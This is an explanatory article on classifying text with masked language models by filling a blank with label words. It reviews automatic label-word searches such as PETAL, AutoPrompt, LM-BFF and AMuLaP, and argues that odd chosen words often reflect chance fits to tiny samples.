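# Why language models work with counterintuitive label words, and whether such choices can be explained or trusted

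## How a language model classifies text by filling in a blank

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each word is at any place in a text. It can be used to sort texts into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The user adds a phrase with a blank to every review, for instance "It was ____.", and picks a word to stand for each class, such as "great" for favourable and "terrible" for unfavourable. If the model gives "great" a higher probability in the blank than "terrible", the review counts as favourable. Researchers developed the method mostly between 2020 and 2022, for models small enough to retrain on ordinary laboratory hardware and for tasks with only a few dozen labelled examples.

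Programs that search automatically for label words sometimes return odd ones, such as "Hi" for "this sentence follows from that one", and the classifiers still work. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) built one such search in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* and left the reason for its choices to future study. Odd words can work partly because the calculation used to fill the blank puts fewer conditions on a label word than common sense suggests.

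### Predicting hidden words

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a Google model on a fill-in-the-gap exercise known as the cloze test. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens in each passage at random, where a token is an entry in the model's vocabulary, either a whole word or a piece of one. They replaced most of these tokens with a marker that means "hidden", and the model had to predict the originals from the text on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model.

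At a fifth of the chosen positions, the program left the token unchanged or replaced it with a random one instead of using the marker. Devlin and colleagues did this because the marker would never appear in the model's later tasks, and they did not want the model to depend on it. Classification by filling in a blank does use the marker, so it stays close to the original training.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated the exercise with about 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as BERT had. They dropped BERT's second exercise, which was to tell whether one passage followed another. Their larger model, RoBERTa-large, has 24 layers, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 355 million parameters (or weights), the numbers that training changes. It was trained only to predict hidden words, so any skill it has at comparing two sentences came from that training.

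Such a model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,024 of them in RoBERTa-large). Each layer updates the vector at every position with information from the other positions. The mask vector is the model's final internal vector at the blank. The model also stores a vector for each vocabulary word, called its output embedding, and scores the word by combining this embedding with the mask vector.

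### Templates and verbalisers

Schick and Schütze (2020) turned this ability into a general method, Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. The user first writes a template, the fixed text wrapped around an input so that the answer becomes a blank to fill. The user then writes a verbaliser, which maps each class to one or more label words, vocabulary words whose scores in the blank count as the score of the class. For example, a template for checking whether two sentences agree can produce "Mia likes pie? ____, Mia hates pie." If "No" scores higher than "Yes" in the blank, the method classifies the sentences as conflicting.

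In PET's basic form, each class has one label word, which no other class shares. Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, later gave a class several words and averaged their scores. Gao and colleagues also tried sets of words but saw no significant gain. A label word must be a single token, and RoBERTa's vocabulary has separate entries for "great" with and without a space before it. Gao and colleagues used the entries with the space because words take that form in the middle of a sentence.

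Schick and Schütze argued that a few labelled examples are rarely enough to define a task. In their example, a text praising the best pizza the writer ever had carries one label, and a text complaining that better sushi costs half as much carries another. These two texts don't settle which label belongs to "Pizza was average. Not worth the price.", because the labels might be about food or about money. The answer is easy once someone explains that the task is to spot remarks about prices. A template with sensible label words is meant to supply that explanation, which is why the choice of word should matter and why odd label words, which seem to explain nothing, are puzzling.

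PET adds several steps to filling in a blank. Schick and Schütze trained a separate model for each pairing of template and verbaliser, used the models together to label a large amount of unlabelled text, and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. With 100 labelled examples of a sentence-comparison task, PET reached 74.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.9 per cent for ordinary training. Some of that gain may come from the unlabelled text and from combining several models, so it is weak evidence about the label words alone.

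### From scores to classes

The score of a word $v$ is the dot product of its output embedding $\mathbf{w}_v$ and the mask vector $\mathbf{h}$, plus any bias $b_v$, a fixed number that the model stores for that word:

$$s(v) = \mathbf{w}_v \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_v$$

To take a dot product, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A softmax then turns scores into probabilities: raise $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divide by the total. In training on hidden words, the total runs over the whole vocabulary. In classification it runs over the label words only. If $v_y$ is the label word of class $y$, the probability of that class for a text $x$ is

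$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(v_y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(v_{y'})}}$$

where the sum covers all the classes.

Gao and colleagues use the example review "No reason to watch it." Their template turns it into "No reason to watch it. It was ____." The following numbers are invented, and the calculation uses vectors of two numbers instead of 1,024 and no biases. The mask vector is (2, 1), and the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the entire vocabulary is 20,000.

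| Word | Output embedding | Score | $e$ to that power | Share among label words | Share in whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | (2, 1) | 5 | 148.4 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| great | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 11.9% | 0.10% |
| boring | (4, 1) | 9 | 8,103.1 | not a label word | 40.5% |

The classifier gives the review an 88 per cent probability of being negative, but this figure only compares "terrible" with "great". Among all the words that could fill the blank, "terrible" has a probability of less than one per cent, far behind "boring". Subtracting ten points from the scores of both label words would leave the classifier's output unchanged, even though the probability of "terrible" filling the blank would fall to about one in three million.

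As in the invented vocabulary, a label word in a real one can be more probable than the other label words and still be unlikely to fill the blank. Schick, Schmid and Schütze point out that with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, the probability that any given word does *not* fill the blank is almost always close to 1.

The same paper says that each of a verbaliser's label words should suit the blank if, and only if, its class is the right one. The formula requires only that, for every text, the right class's word score higher than the other label words, even if none of them suits the blank. The formula therefore allows an arbitrary label word, one with no evident relation to its class, such as "cat" for "positive". Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model ranks such words usefully.

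### What prompting does without

The usual way to build a classifier from BERT or RoBERTa is to add a new layer rather than use label words. Devlin and colleagues put a special token at the start of every input and fed that token's final vector into a layer with one row of weights per class. For two classes, RoBERTa-large needs 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new parameters. These start at random values, and Gao and colleagues argue that 32 labelled examples are not much to train them on.

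A classifier with label words adds no parameters, because it uses the existing output embeddings of "great" and "terrible" in place of the two new rows. These embeddings already hold what the model learned about those words from its training text. Training on the task may still change all 355 million existing weights.

Researchers also use small added classifiers to test what can be read from a model's internal vectors. They train the classifier, called a probe, on those vectors and leave the model's weights unchanged.

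### The tasks

Most of the evidence on label words comes from a handful of public English datasets. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, positive or negative. SNLI and MNLI are tests of natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). MRPC has pairs of sentences that may or may not be paraphrases of each other. TREC has questions to sort by the kind of answer they call for. Gao and colleagues wrote these templates and label words by hand:

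| Task | Classes | Text with the blank | Label words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | positive, negative | review, then: It was ____. | great, terrible |
| SNLI, MNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | first sentence? ____, second sentence | Yes, Maybe, No |
| MRPC | equivalent, not equivalent | first sentence ____, second sentence | Yes, No |
| TREC | abbreviation, entity, description, human, location, number | ____: question | Expression, Entity, Description, Human, Location, Number |

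Film reviews fit the scheme easily, since a reviewer might well write "It was great". TREC questions fit less well, since few people put "Entity:" before a question, and "Expression" is not an obvious word for questions about abbreviations.

### Three ways to use a label word

Zero-shot use means applying the model to a task with no training on that task and no examples in the prompt (the text that the user gives it). The classification then depends on the scores that the model already produces. If "great" does not tend to score higher, relative to "terrible", after good reviews than after bad ones, the only fix is a different word or template.

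Prompt-based fine-tuning updates the model's weights on labelled examples so that the correct label word scores highest in the blank. Each training step raises the probability of the correct class under a softmax over the label words, so the model can learn a link between class and word that was weak or missing before. Because the softmax leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, this training does not directly make the label word a more natural filler. Schick and Schütze added a little ordinary hidden-word training to limit how much the model forgot, but they excluded the blank from this extra training.

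In-context learning puts labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt might contain several reviews with their blanks filled by "great" or "terrible", followed by a new review with its blank open. The label words are then part of the input as well as candidates for the output, so the model can infer from the examples which word goes with which kind of text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, made this approach well known in 2020.

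Gao and colleagues compared all of these methods, and ordinary fine-tuning through a new layer, on RoBERTa-large. They used 16 labelled examples per class for fine-tuning and 32 in total for in-context learning, and averaged the results over five random draws of the examples. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for MRPC, where they are F1 scores, which penalise both missed paraphrases and pairs wrongly labelled as paraphrases.

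| Task | Always the commonest class | Zero-shot | In-context learning | New layer, fine-tuned | Prompt-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 92.7 |
| SNLI | 33.8 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 77.2 |
| MNLI | 32.7 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 68.3 |
| TREC | 18.8 | 32.0 | 26.2 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| MRPC | 81.2 | 61.9 | 45.7 | 76.6 | 74.5 |

A model that classifies film reviews with the label words "great" and "terrible" reaches most of its final accuracy before any fine-tuning. When it classifies questions by type, nearly all of the final accuracy comes from fine-tuning, even with hand-picked label words. A good score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the label words suited the task at the start.

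The new layer trails prompt-based fine-tuning by almost 29 points on SNLI, though the gap closes at around 256 examples per class, and it is ahead on TREC. The MRPC results warrant caution for every method, because always answering "equivalent" gets a higher F1 score than any method in the table. In-context learning adds little here, and Gao and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa-large is too small for it.

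Programs built on generative models still use label words when they need a probability for each class rather than a written reply. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) classifies rows of tables by adding up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes" as the next token. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) compares "yes" with "no" at a single masked position. Rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, also use label words. One reranker in *BTZSC* (2026) computes its score from "yes" and "no" alone, and the method in *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) can use letters such as "A" and "B", one for each candidate.

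## The odd words that automatic searches found

To choose label words by hand, a user needs to understand the task and have some idea of which words the model handles well. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups wrote programs that choose the words from labelled examples instead. The simplest program would try every verbaliser and keep the one that makes the correct labels most probable. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three classes allow about 125 trillion combinations, so each group needed a shortcut. The shortcuts use different criteria to choose words, which affects which odd words they find.

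### One class against the rest

Schick and colleagues named their search PETAL, for "PET with Automatic Labels". It picks the word for each class separately by checking how well each word distinguishes texts in that class from all other texts. For three classes, this takes 150,000 checks instead of 125 trillion.

For a word $w$ and a text $x$, let $p(w \mid x)$ be the probability that $w$ fills the blank, out of the whole vocabulary. A good word for class $y$ has a high probability on the $n_y$ training texts in the class and a low one on the other $N - n_y$. The standard way to measure this is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse:

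$$L_{\text{CE}}(w) = -\sum_{x \in y} \log p(w \mid x) - \frac{n_y}{N - n_y} \sum_{x \notin y} \log\bigl(1 - p(w \mid x)\bigr)$$

The fraction before the second sum stops the other classes from outweighing $y$ just because they have more texts.

Cross-entropy fails here because, in so large a vocabulary, $1 - p$ is almost always close to 1. Its logarithm is then close to 0, and the second sum nearly vanishes. The first sum favours words that are probable in the texts of class $y$, even if they are just as probable everywhere else. Schick and colleagues therefore used the ratio between the probability that the word fills the blank and the probability that it does not:

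$$L_{\text{LR}}(w) = -\sum_{x \in y} \log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{1 - p(w \mid x)} + \frac{n_y}{N - n_y} \sum_{x \notin y} \log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{1 - p(w \mid x)}$$

A word that is equally likely inside and outside the class now gets no credit. In the following invented example, one text is about computers and the other is about something else. The search chooses the word with the lower penalty.

| Word | Probability, computer text | Probability, other text | Cross-entropy | Likelihood ratio |
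|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5% | 5% | 3.05 | 0 |
| hardware | 0.1% | 0.001% | 6.91 | −4.61 |

Cross-entropy picks "the", and the likelihood ratio picks "hardware", which is a hundred times more likely after the computer text than after the other text.

The same thing happened on real data. Yahoo Questions is a set of questions and answers in ten categories, and Schick and colleagues used five labelled examples from each category. When they ranked words by cross-entropy, "the" was among the top three for nine of the ten categories. When they used the likelihood ratio instead, the top words for Science were "PLoS" (a scientific publisher), "biomedical" and "phylogen".

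These words fit the category, but they are rare because the ratio ignores how likely a word is overall. Schick and colleagues therefore first narrowed the candidates to the 10,000 real words that occur most often in the task's unlabelled texts, and then, for each class, to the 1,000 that the model gives the highest probability in that class's examples. The top words for Science became "scientists", "Physics" and "scientist".

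Natural language inference was harder. Schick and Schütze had already published a greedy search alongside PET. It starts by giving every class a random word, then repeatedly replaces words with ones that work better alongside the current words for the other classes. To reduce the influence of the random start, it uses many starting assignments. Schick and colleagues ran both searches on MNLI with 50 labelled examples. These are the first five words that each search returned for each class:

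| Class | Older greedy search | PETAL |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | prompted, contacted, randomly, monitor, database | Register, Computer, Yes, Yeah, Alan |
| neutral | sales, Detroit, revenue, earliest, roads | she, he, both, god, meaning |
| contradiction | insists, Kings, insist, contrary, disagree | but, yet, whereas, Yet, except |

Nearly all of PETAL's words for contradiction are sensible, but only some of its words for entailment are. Schick and colleagues conceded that neither search found good words for the neutral class. "Register" also appears further down the greedy search's list for entailment. Since two quite different procedures produced it, the random start is unlikely to be the reason, but the 50 examples could be if both searches used the same ones.

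Schick and colleagues then gave each class ten words and ran the rest of the PET procedure. On MNLI, PETAL's words, which included "Register", "Computer", "Alan" and "Howard", reached 62.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.9 for hand-picked words, 52.6 for the greedy search and 49.2 for words drawn at random. However, the ten words for entailment also include "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure" and "Clear", and the classifier averages the scores of all ten, so the sensible words may account for most of the accuracy. Hand-picked words had a larger lead on Yahoo Questions (66.2 against 62.9) and on Yelp restaurant reviews, where the classes are star ratings (60.0 against 55.9).

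The shortcut has a drawback when there are three or more classes. Schick and colleagues showed that trying every verbaliser would favour words that score higher than their highest-scoring rival, whereas PETAL favours words that score higher than the average of their rivals. If the right word scores 5 and the other two score 6 and 0, the right word is two points above its rivals' average, but the classifier still picks the word that scores 6 and gets the text wrong.

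### Words taken from a trained classifier

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, tried to measure what BERT and RoBERTa had learned about a task before any training on it. They changed only the prompt, not the models' weights. Their program adds a few "trigger" tokens to every input and replaces them one at a time with tokens that make the correct label words more probable. It shortlists replacements by estimating each token's effect from the model's gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input changes), then runs the model on the shortlist and keeps the best.

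The program chooses the label words before it chooses the triggers, in two steps. First it trains a simple classifier on the mask vectors of the labelled examples. If $\mathbf{h}$ is a mask vector, and $\mathbf{u}_y$ and $\beta_y$ are the weights and bias that the classifier learns for class $y$, then

$$p(y \mid \mathbf{h}) \propto e^{\mathbf{u}_y \cdot \mathbf{h} + \beta_y}$$

Then it feeds the classifier the output embedding of each vocabulary word in place of a mask vector. The words that the classifier most confidently assigns to a class become that class's label words. The probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities that the language model gives those words in the blank.

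This second step works only if output embeddings and mask vectors are similar enough for one classifier to handle both. It also doesn't check whether a candidate is a whole word or is likely to fill the blank. For film reviews, one BERT search returned "partnership", "extraordinary" and "##bla" for positive, and "worse", "persisted" and "unconstitutional" for negative. BERT uses "##" to mark a fragment that continues a word. For natural language inference, the results for entailment were "##found", "##ways" and "Agency".

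On SST-2, without any fine-tuning, RoBERTa reached 91.4 per cent accuracy with an automatic prompt and 85.2 per cent with a hand-written one that used "fantastic" and "terrible". The automatic prompt also had its own trigger words (the best for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally"), so the comparison doesn't show that the automatic label words were better. The search also used far more labelled data than the few dozen examples in most work on label words. Going from one label word per class to three raised accuracy by about ten points for RoBERTa and five for BERT.

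Shin and colleagues tested natural language inference on SICK-E, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. On a version with equal numbers of the three classes, RoBERTa reached 69.3 per cent and BERT 55.4, where guessing would give 33.3. They also measured precision, which is the share of the pairs assigned to a class that really belong to it:

| Class | Example label words (BERT) | Precision, BERT | Precision, RoBERTa |
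|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | Nobody, nobody, nor | 74.9% | 84.9% |
| entailment | ##found, ##ways, Agency | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| neutral | ##ponents, ##lary, ##uated | 36.8% | 57.3% |

Precision was highest where the words are readable. Shin and colleagues suggested that the method may work better for concepts that ordinary words express easily. Three classes are little evidence for that, and the paper's other results point to another explanation. A probe on RoBERTa's vectors, which uses no label words, classified 91.1 per cent of pairs correctly when separating only contradiction from entailment, but 49.4 per cent when the neutral class was included. The neutral class seems to be hard to detect whatever the label words are. Readable words might therefore be a result of easy detection, since the search has a stronger signal when a class stands out clearly in the mask vectors.

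The fragments carry some information. If "##found", "##ways" and "Agency" had no connection with entailment, BERT's precision on that class would have been about 33 per cent, but it was 54. Its precision on the neutral class was only slightly better than chance. Neither automatic nor hand-written prompts did much better than chance in early tests on pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP) and on RTE, a two-class inference task.

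### Every combination of likely words

Gao and colleagues designed the search in their method, LM-BFF, for very little data. Besides the 16 training examples per class, it uses another 16 per class, the development set, for choosing between options. It keeps the template fixed and goes through three steps:

1. For each class, add up each vocabulary word's log probability of filling the blank over the 16 training examples, and keep the 100 words with the highest totals.
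2. Try every combination of one word per class, and keep the 100 combinations with the best zero-shot accuracy on the training examples.
3. Fine-tune the model separately with each of these 100 combinations, and rank them by accuracy on the development set.

The second step has 10,000 combinations to try for two classes and a million for three. This is feasible because the model processes each example only once, and testing a combination after that only requires comparing stored scores.

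The first step can shortlist the same word for every class if that word is likely whatever the input, a weakness that Schick and colleagues corrected in PETAL. The second step compensates by testing whether the words separate the classes. But it tests them as a set, so with three classes, a word that adds little could be selected alongside two that separate the classes well.

These are the three best combinations for some of the tasks, with the words listed in the order of the classes. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical.

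| Task | Classes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | positive / negative | irresistible / pathetic | wonderful / bad | delicious / bad |
| SNLI | entailment / neutral / contradiction | Alright / Watch / Except | Hi / Watch / Worse | Regardless / Fortunately / Unless |
| MNLI | entailment / neutral / contradiction | Fine / Plus / Otherwise | There / Plus / Otherwise | Meaning / Plus / Otherwise |
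| QNLI | answer / no answer | Okay / Nonetheless | Notably / Yet | Specifically / Notably |
| QQP | duplicate / not duplicate | Me / Since | Um / Best | Ironically / Beyond |
| MRPC | paraphrase / not paraphrase | Rather / Alas | At / Thus | Instead / Moreover |
| CoLA | grammatical / not grammatical | one / proof | wrong / sad | misleading / disappointing |

The words for film reviews are ordinary, and most of the odd ones belong to tasks with two sentences. CoLA is an exception because it has single sentences but uses "wrong" for the grammatical ones. On MNLI, "Plus" and "Otherwise" appear in all three combinations, while the entailment word changes from "Fine" to "There" to "Meaning". This suggests that the classification depended heavily on those two words and that many words would have worked for entailment.

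On QNLI, "Notably" stands for "answer" when the other label word is "Yet" and for "no answer" when the other is "Specifically". Both pairings can work because the classifier only compares the two words' scores, so a label word doesn't have to describe its class. When the sentence contains the answer, the score for "Notably" can rise relative to "Yet" and still fall relative to "Specifically".

Gao and colleagues searched for templates and label words separately, using hand-picked label words in the first search and hand-written templates in the second. Their appendix table is easy to misread because it prints the automatic templates next to the automatic label words. For example, "Hi / Watch / Worse" is on the same line as a template containing "in this case", but the search used those words with a hand-written template, which put "Hi" between the two sentences, followed by a comma. The template's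 exact punctuation is slightly uncertain, since the paper's list of hand-written templates has a question mark after the first sentence and its analysis of the label words leaves it out.

The automatically chosen words did about as well as the hand-picked ones after fine-tuning. The last column gives the standard deviation of the hand-picked result over five random draws of the examples. MRPC's figures are F1 scores.

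| Task | Hand-picked words | Automatic words | Automatic template and words | Standard deviation, hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 0.9 |
| SNLI | 77.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 3.7 |
| TREC | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 5.1 |
| MRPC | 74.5 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 5.3 |

Gao and colleagues called the automatic words "considerably worse" on SNLI, but the 1.6-point gap is less than half the standard deviation. Their leads on TREC and MRPC are also within the normal variation between draws. These figures support the modest claim that words from the search perform about as well as words chosen by a person.

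TREC is also weak evidence for automatic search, because the search relied on human help. Gao and colleagues found that likelihood alone gave noisy candidates, so they kept the top 1,000 words per class instead of 100, then chose the 30 closest to their hand-picked label words. One result still used "Culture" for questions about people and "Assignment" for questions about places.

These scores are averages over five draws, but the words in the appendix come from one draw, in which "Hi / Watch / Worse" ranked second. Gao and colleagues did not publish that combination's accuracy. SNLI's development set has only 48 examples, so one example changes accuracy by about two points, and luck could easily change the order of the top few combinations.

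### Several words for each class

In *Automatic Multi-Label Prompting*, Wang, Xu and McAuley (2022) proposed a simpler method, AMuLaP. For each class, it averages the probability the model gives each vocabulary word in the blank over that class's training examples. It then assigns each word to the class where its average is highest and keeps the most probable words in each class. The probability of a class is the sum of its words' probabilities. The search needs only the model's output probabilities, with no training and no access to the model's weights.

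When Wang and colleagues removed the rule that a word can belong to only one class, the average score after fine-tuning fell from 66.8 to 56.9. Without the rule, "good" would have ranked second among the words for positive film reviews and ninth among those for negative ones. If one word stands for two classes, training raises that word's score for texts in either class, so its score cannot be used to distinguish them.

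The method returned these words for three inference tasks, all with the same template. RTE and QNLI have no separate neutral class.

| Task | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction, or not entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Yes, Indeed, Also, Currently | Historically, Suddenly, Apparently, And | No, However, Instead, Unfortunately |
| QNLI | Yes, Historically, Overall, Indeed | | Well, First, However, Unfortunately |
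| RTE | Yes, Today, Specifically, Additionally | | However, Ironically, Also, Indeed |

"Yes" always stands for entailment and "However" for a label other than entailment, but other words change meaning between datasets. "Historically" stands for entailment in QNLI and neutral in MNLI. "Indeed" stands for entailment in MNLI and QNLI but for non-entailment in RTE. Every row uses the same model and template, so these differences must come from the texts or from which examples were sampled.

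Some of this movement follows from the procedure. AMuLaP assigns every word to a class, however small the difference between its averages, and then ranks words by probability rather than by that difference. A common word can therefore rank near the top of a class's list even if its averages are almost equal. PETAL's likelihood ratio ranks words by the difference and ignores how common they are, so it tends to favour rare words. Wang and colleagues noticed that their method, AMuLaP, mostly collects common words, while the other searches lean towards rare ones.

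One label for paraphrases in MRPC was the marker that RoBERTa uses for the end of a text. Wang and colleagues called it meaningless and attributed it to the formatting of RoBERTa's training text. They argued that using several words per class limits the harm from such labels. With a single word per class, the average score fell by 3.6 points without fine-tuning and by 1.1 points with it.

### The searches compared

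Wang and colleagues also tested PETAL and LM-BFF's label search under the same conditions as their own method, using RoBERTa-large, Gao and colleagues' hand-written templates and 16 examples per class. Their comparison averages results over eight test sets and doesn't include AutoPrompt.

| Label words | MNLI, no fine-tuning | MNLI, fine-tuned | SST-2, no fine-tuning | SST-2, fine-tuned | Average, no fine-tuning | Average, fine-tuned |
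|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 50.8 | 68.3 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 50.2 | 64.3 |
| PETAL, cross-entropy | 48.8 | 57.5 | 75.6 | 92.6 | 47.1 | 53.7 |
| PETAL, likelihood ratio | 38.6 | 64.0 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 44.4 | 63.4 |
| LM-BFF | 41.6 | 64.8 | 84.3 | 93.5 | 51.6 | 66.1 |
| AMuLaP | 50.8 | 70.6 | 87.0 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 66.8 |

On film reviews, every search except cross-entropy matches or beats the hand-picked words, with or without fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, since most of the words the searches found for this task are sensible. Cross-entropy's weaker result is consistent with its flaw, which put "great" and "amazing" on the lists for both positive and negative reviews.

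On MNLI, before fine-tuning, LM-BFF's words score nine points below the hand-picked ones. PETAL's likelihood-ratio words score twelve points below them, and only about six points above always choosing the most common class. After fine-tuning, both sets are within about four points of the hand-picked words. Their performance on MNLI therefore comes mostly from fine-tuning, and much less from their scores in the model before fine-tuning.

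The comparison also shows how much such scores vary. Wang and colleagues used the code that Gao and colleagues had released and measured 93.5 per cent for LM-BFF's words on SST-2, whereas Gao and colleagues had reported 91.5. This 2-point difference is larger than the 1.2-point lead that hand-picked words had in the original paper, so little can be concluded from which set of words scored higher.

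Odd results also occur with whole phrases and with models other than masked language models. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Label Sequence Generation for Prompting Sequence-to-sequence Models*, used T5, a Google model that can fill a gap with a phrase. Ranking phrases by likelihood alone again gave generic answers, with "Yes" ranked first for all three SNLI classes. They then ranked each phrase by its average log probability on examples in the class minus its average on examples outside it, almost the same comparison as PETAL's likelihood ratio. The top phrases for the three classes became "Yes", "In this video" and "Next".

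With those methods, T5 reached 62.7 per cent on SNLI. One set of hand-written prompts reached 40.8 per cent, and another, which earlier researchers had refined with more care, reached 64.1. Whether a method does as well as hand-picking therefore depends on which hand-written prompts it is compared with. Yu and colleagues still described some of their phrases for harder tasks as counterintuitive. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the phrase for "yes" was "is used." and the phrase for "no" was "is an adjective."

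### What Gao and colleagues left open

In their appendix, Gao and colleagues wrote that it is "still unclear why the language model picks these words", and that some of them work well. Strictly speaking, the search picks the words using the model's scores. The puzzle involves three questions, which can have different answers.

To be chosen for SNLI, "Hi" had to be among the 100 most likely words for the blank in 16 entailment pairs, so it was not a wildly improbable filler. It then had to belong to one of the best 100 of a million label-word combinations, and do well on 48 more examples after fine-tuning. To explain why the search returned "Hi", we would need to know how it passed each step and whether it would do so again with different examples.

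**Why does the model score the word as it does?** This question concerns the model before any training on the task. If the score of "Hi" really does rise relative to those of "Watch" and "Worse" when the second sentence follows from the first, something in RoBERTa's original training must have caused it. It is also possible that entailment hardly affects the score of "Hi" and that changes in the other two words' scores separate the classes.

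Fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, so the final classifier may depend little on the scores that "Hi" had before training. If fine-tuning could make almost any three words work, that would explain why the trained classifier works, but not why the search returned "Hi" rather than "Hello".

The third question has a different answer for AutoPrompt's words, because Shin and colleagues never changed the model's weights. The scores for "##found" depended on BERT's original weights and on trigger tokens that the program had chosen to suit the label words.

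## The view that small samples pick the words

LM-BFF's search returned "Hi" for entailment after testing a million word combinations on 48 labelled sentence pairs. With so many combinations and so few examples, some will score well by luck. On this view, "Hi" need not suit the model better than other words. It happened to fit the sample, and another 48 pairs would probably have produced a different word. This explanation needs no theory of how "Hi" relates to entailment, and researchers can test it by changing the examples, which should change the words too.

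Gao and colleagues themselves warned that a search through all possible assignments would overfit, because with few labelled examples it would "tend to uncover spurious correlations". These are matches between a word's scores and the labels that hold in the sample but not in new texts. To counter this, they used the shortlist of 100 likely words per class.

### How many combinations succeed by luck

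Take a task with two classes and 16 training examples of each. Suppose that a pair of label words has nothing to do with the classes, so it gets each text right with probability one half, like a coin flip. The probability that it gets at least $k$ of the 32 texts right is

$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^{32}} \sum_{i=k}^{32} \binom{32}{i}$$

where $\binom{32}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ texts out of 32. For $k = 24$, the probability is 0.0035. Two shortlists of 100 words give 10,000 pairs, while a full vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion.

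| Texts right, out of 32 | Probability for one coin-flip pair | Expected number in 10,000 pairs | Expected number in 2.5 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or more | 0.35% | 35 | 8.8 million |
| 26 or more | 0.027% | 2.7 | 669,000 |
| 28 or more | 0.00097% | 0.1 | 24,000 |
| 30 or more | 0.000012% | 0.001 | 308 |

Before any training, "great" and "terrible" classify 83.6 per cent of film reviews correctly, or about 27 out of 32. In a search of the full vocabulary, thousands of meaningless pairs would beat them. After shortlisting, the best of 10,000 meaningless pairs would probably get 26 or 27 right, about as many as "great" and "terrible". The shortlist therefore removes most of the risk of picking a meaningless pair for film reviews. It would help much less on a task where the best words get only 20 of 32 texts right.

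Luck can have a larger effect with three classes. A random guess is right one time in three, so among a million combinations with random predictions, about 109 would classify at least 29 of the 48 training examples (60 per cent) correctly. The search keeps only 100 combinations for fine-tuning, so combinations that did well by chance could take every place. The hand-picked words "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" classify 49.5 per cent of SNLI's test pairs correctly before training. At that rate, they would get about 24 of the 48 training examples right, which would usually be too few for the search to keep them.

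Real word pairs are not independent. The 10,000 pairs contain at most 200 different words, so if "epic" happens to score higher on the sample's positive reviews than on its negative ones, it will do well with many of its 100 partners. Words with similar meanings also tend to score high or low on the same reviews, so "epic / awful" and "epic / terrible" misclassify many of the same reviews. This overlap makes the number of lucky pairs vary much more between samples, though the average is still 35. If the pairs were independent, nearly every sample would produce between 23 and 47 lucky pairs, but with the overlap, one sample might produce hundreds and the next none.

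The coin-flip model also overstates how often some pairs score well by chance. If one word is far more common than the other, the pair may give every text the same answer and get exactly 16 right. A pair that does this can't score well by chance. The figures in the table are therefore a rough guide, and the true number of lucky pairs may be lower.

### Ranking the last hundred

The search then fine-tunes the model with each of the 100 surviving combinations and ranks them on the development set, which has 32 new examples for a two-class task. If a classifier's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ examples has a standard error of

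$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{32}} \approx 0.053$$

for $p = 0.9$. This is about five percentage points, and most of the differences between good label words are smaller. If two classifiers with true accuracies of 88 and 92 per cent made their mistakes independently, the worse one would tie with or beat the better one 37 per cent of the time. In practice, they would share some of their mistakes, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

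Suppose that all 100 combinations had a true accuracy of 90 per cent. On average, about three of them would get all 32 development examples right, and the search would select one of these. The development examples can eliminate combinations that did well only on the training examples, but they cannot rank the good ones.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how much this coarse measurement lowers performance. They kept the hand-picked words and used development sets of different sizes to choose training settings, such as the learning rate. A development set ten times as large as the training set raised accuracy from 77.2 to 79.7 per cent on SNLI and from 84.8 to 89.3 on TREC. It raised the F1 score on MRPC from 74.5 to 80.9, but the gain on SST-2 was only 0.3 points. If the usual development set is too small for choosing well among a few training settings, it is probably also too small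 for choosing well among 100 sets of words.

### Odd words and weak signals

If chance determines which words are chosen, odd ones should appear mainly in tasks where even sensible words separate the classes poorly. Gao and colleagues published enough results for a rough check. The table covers tasks with two classes of roughly equal size, where guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy of hand-picked words before training | Top pair from the search |
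|---|---|---|
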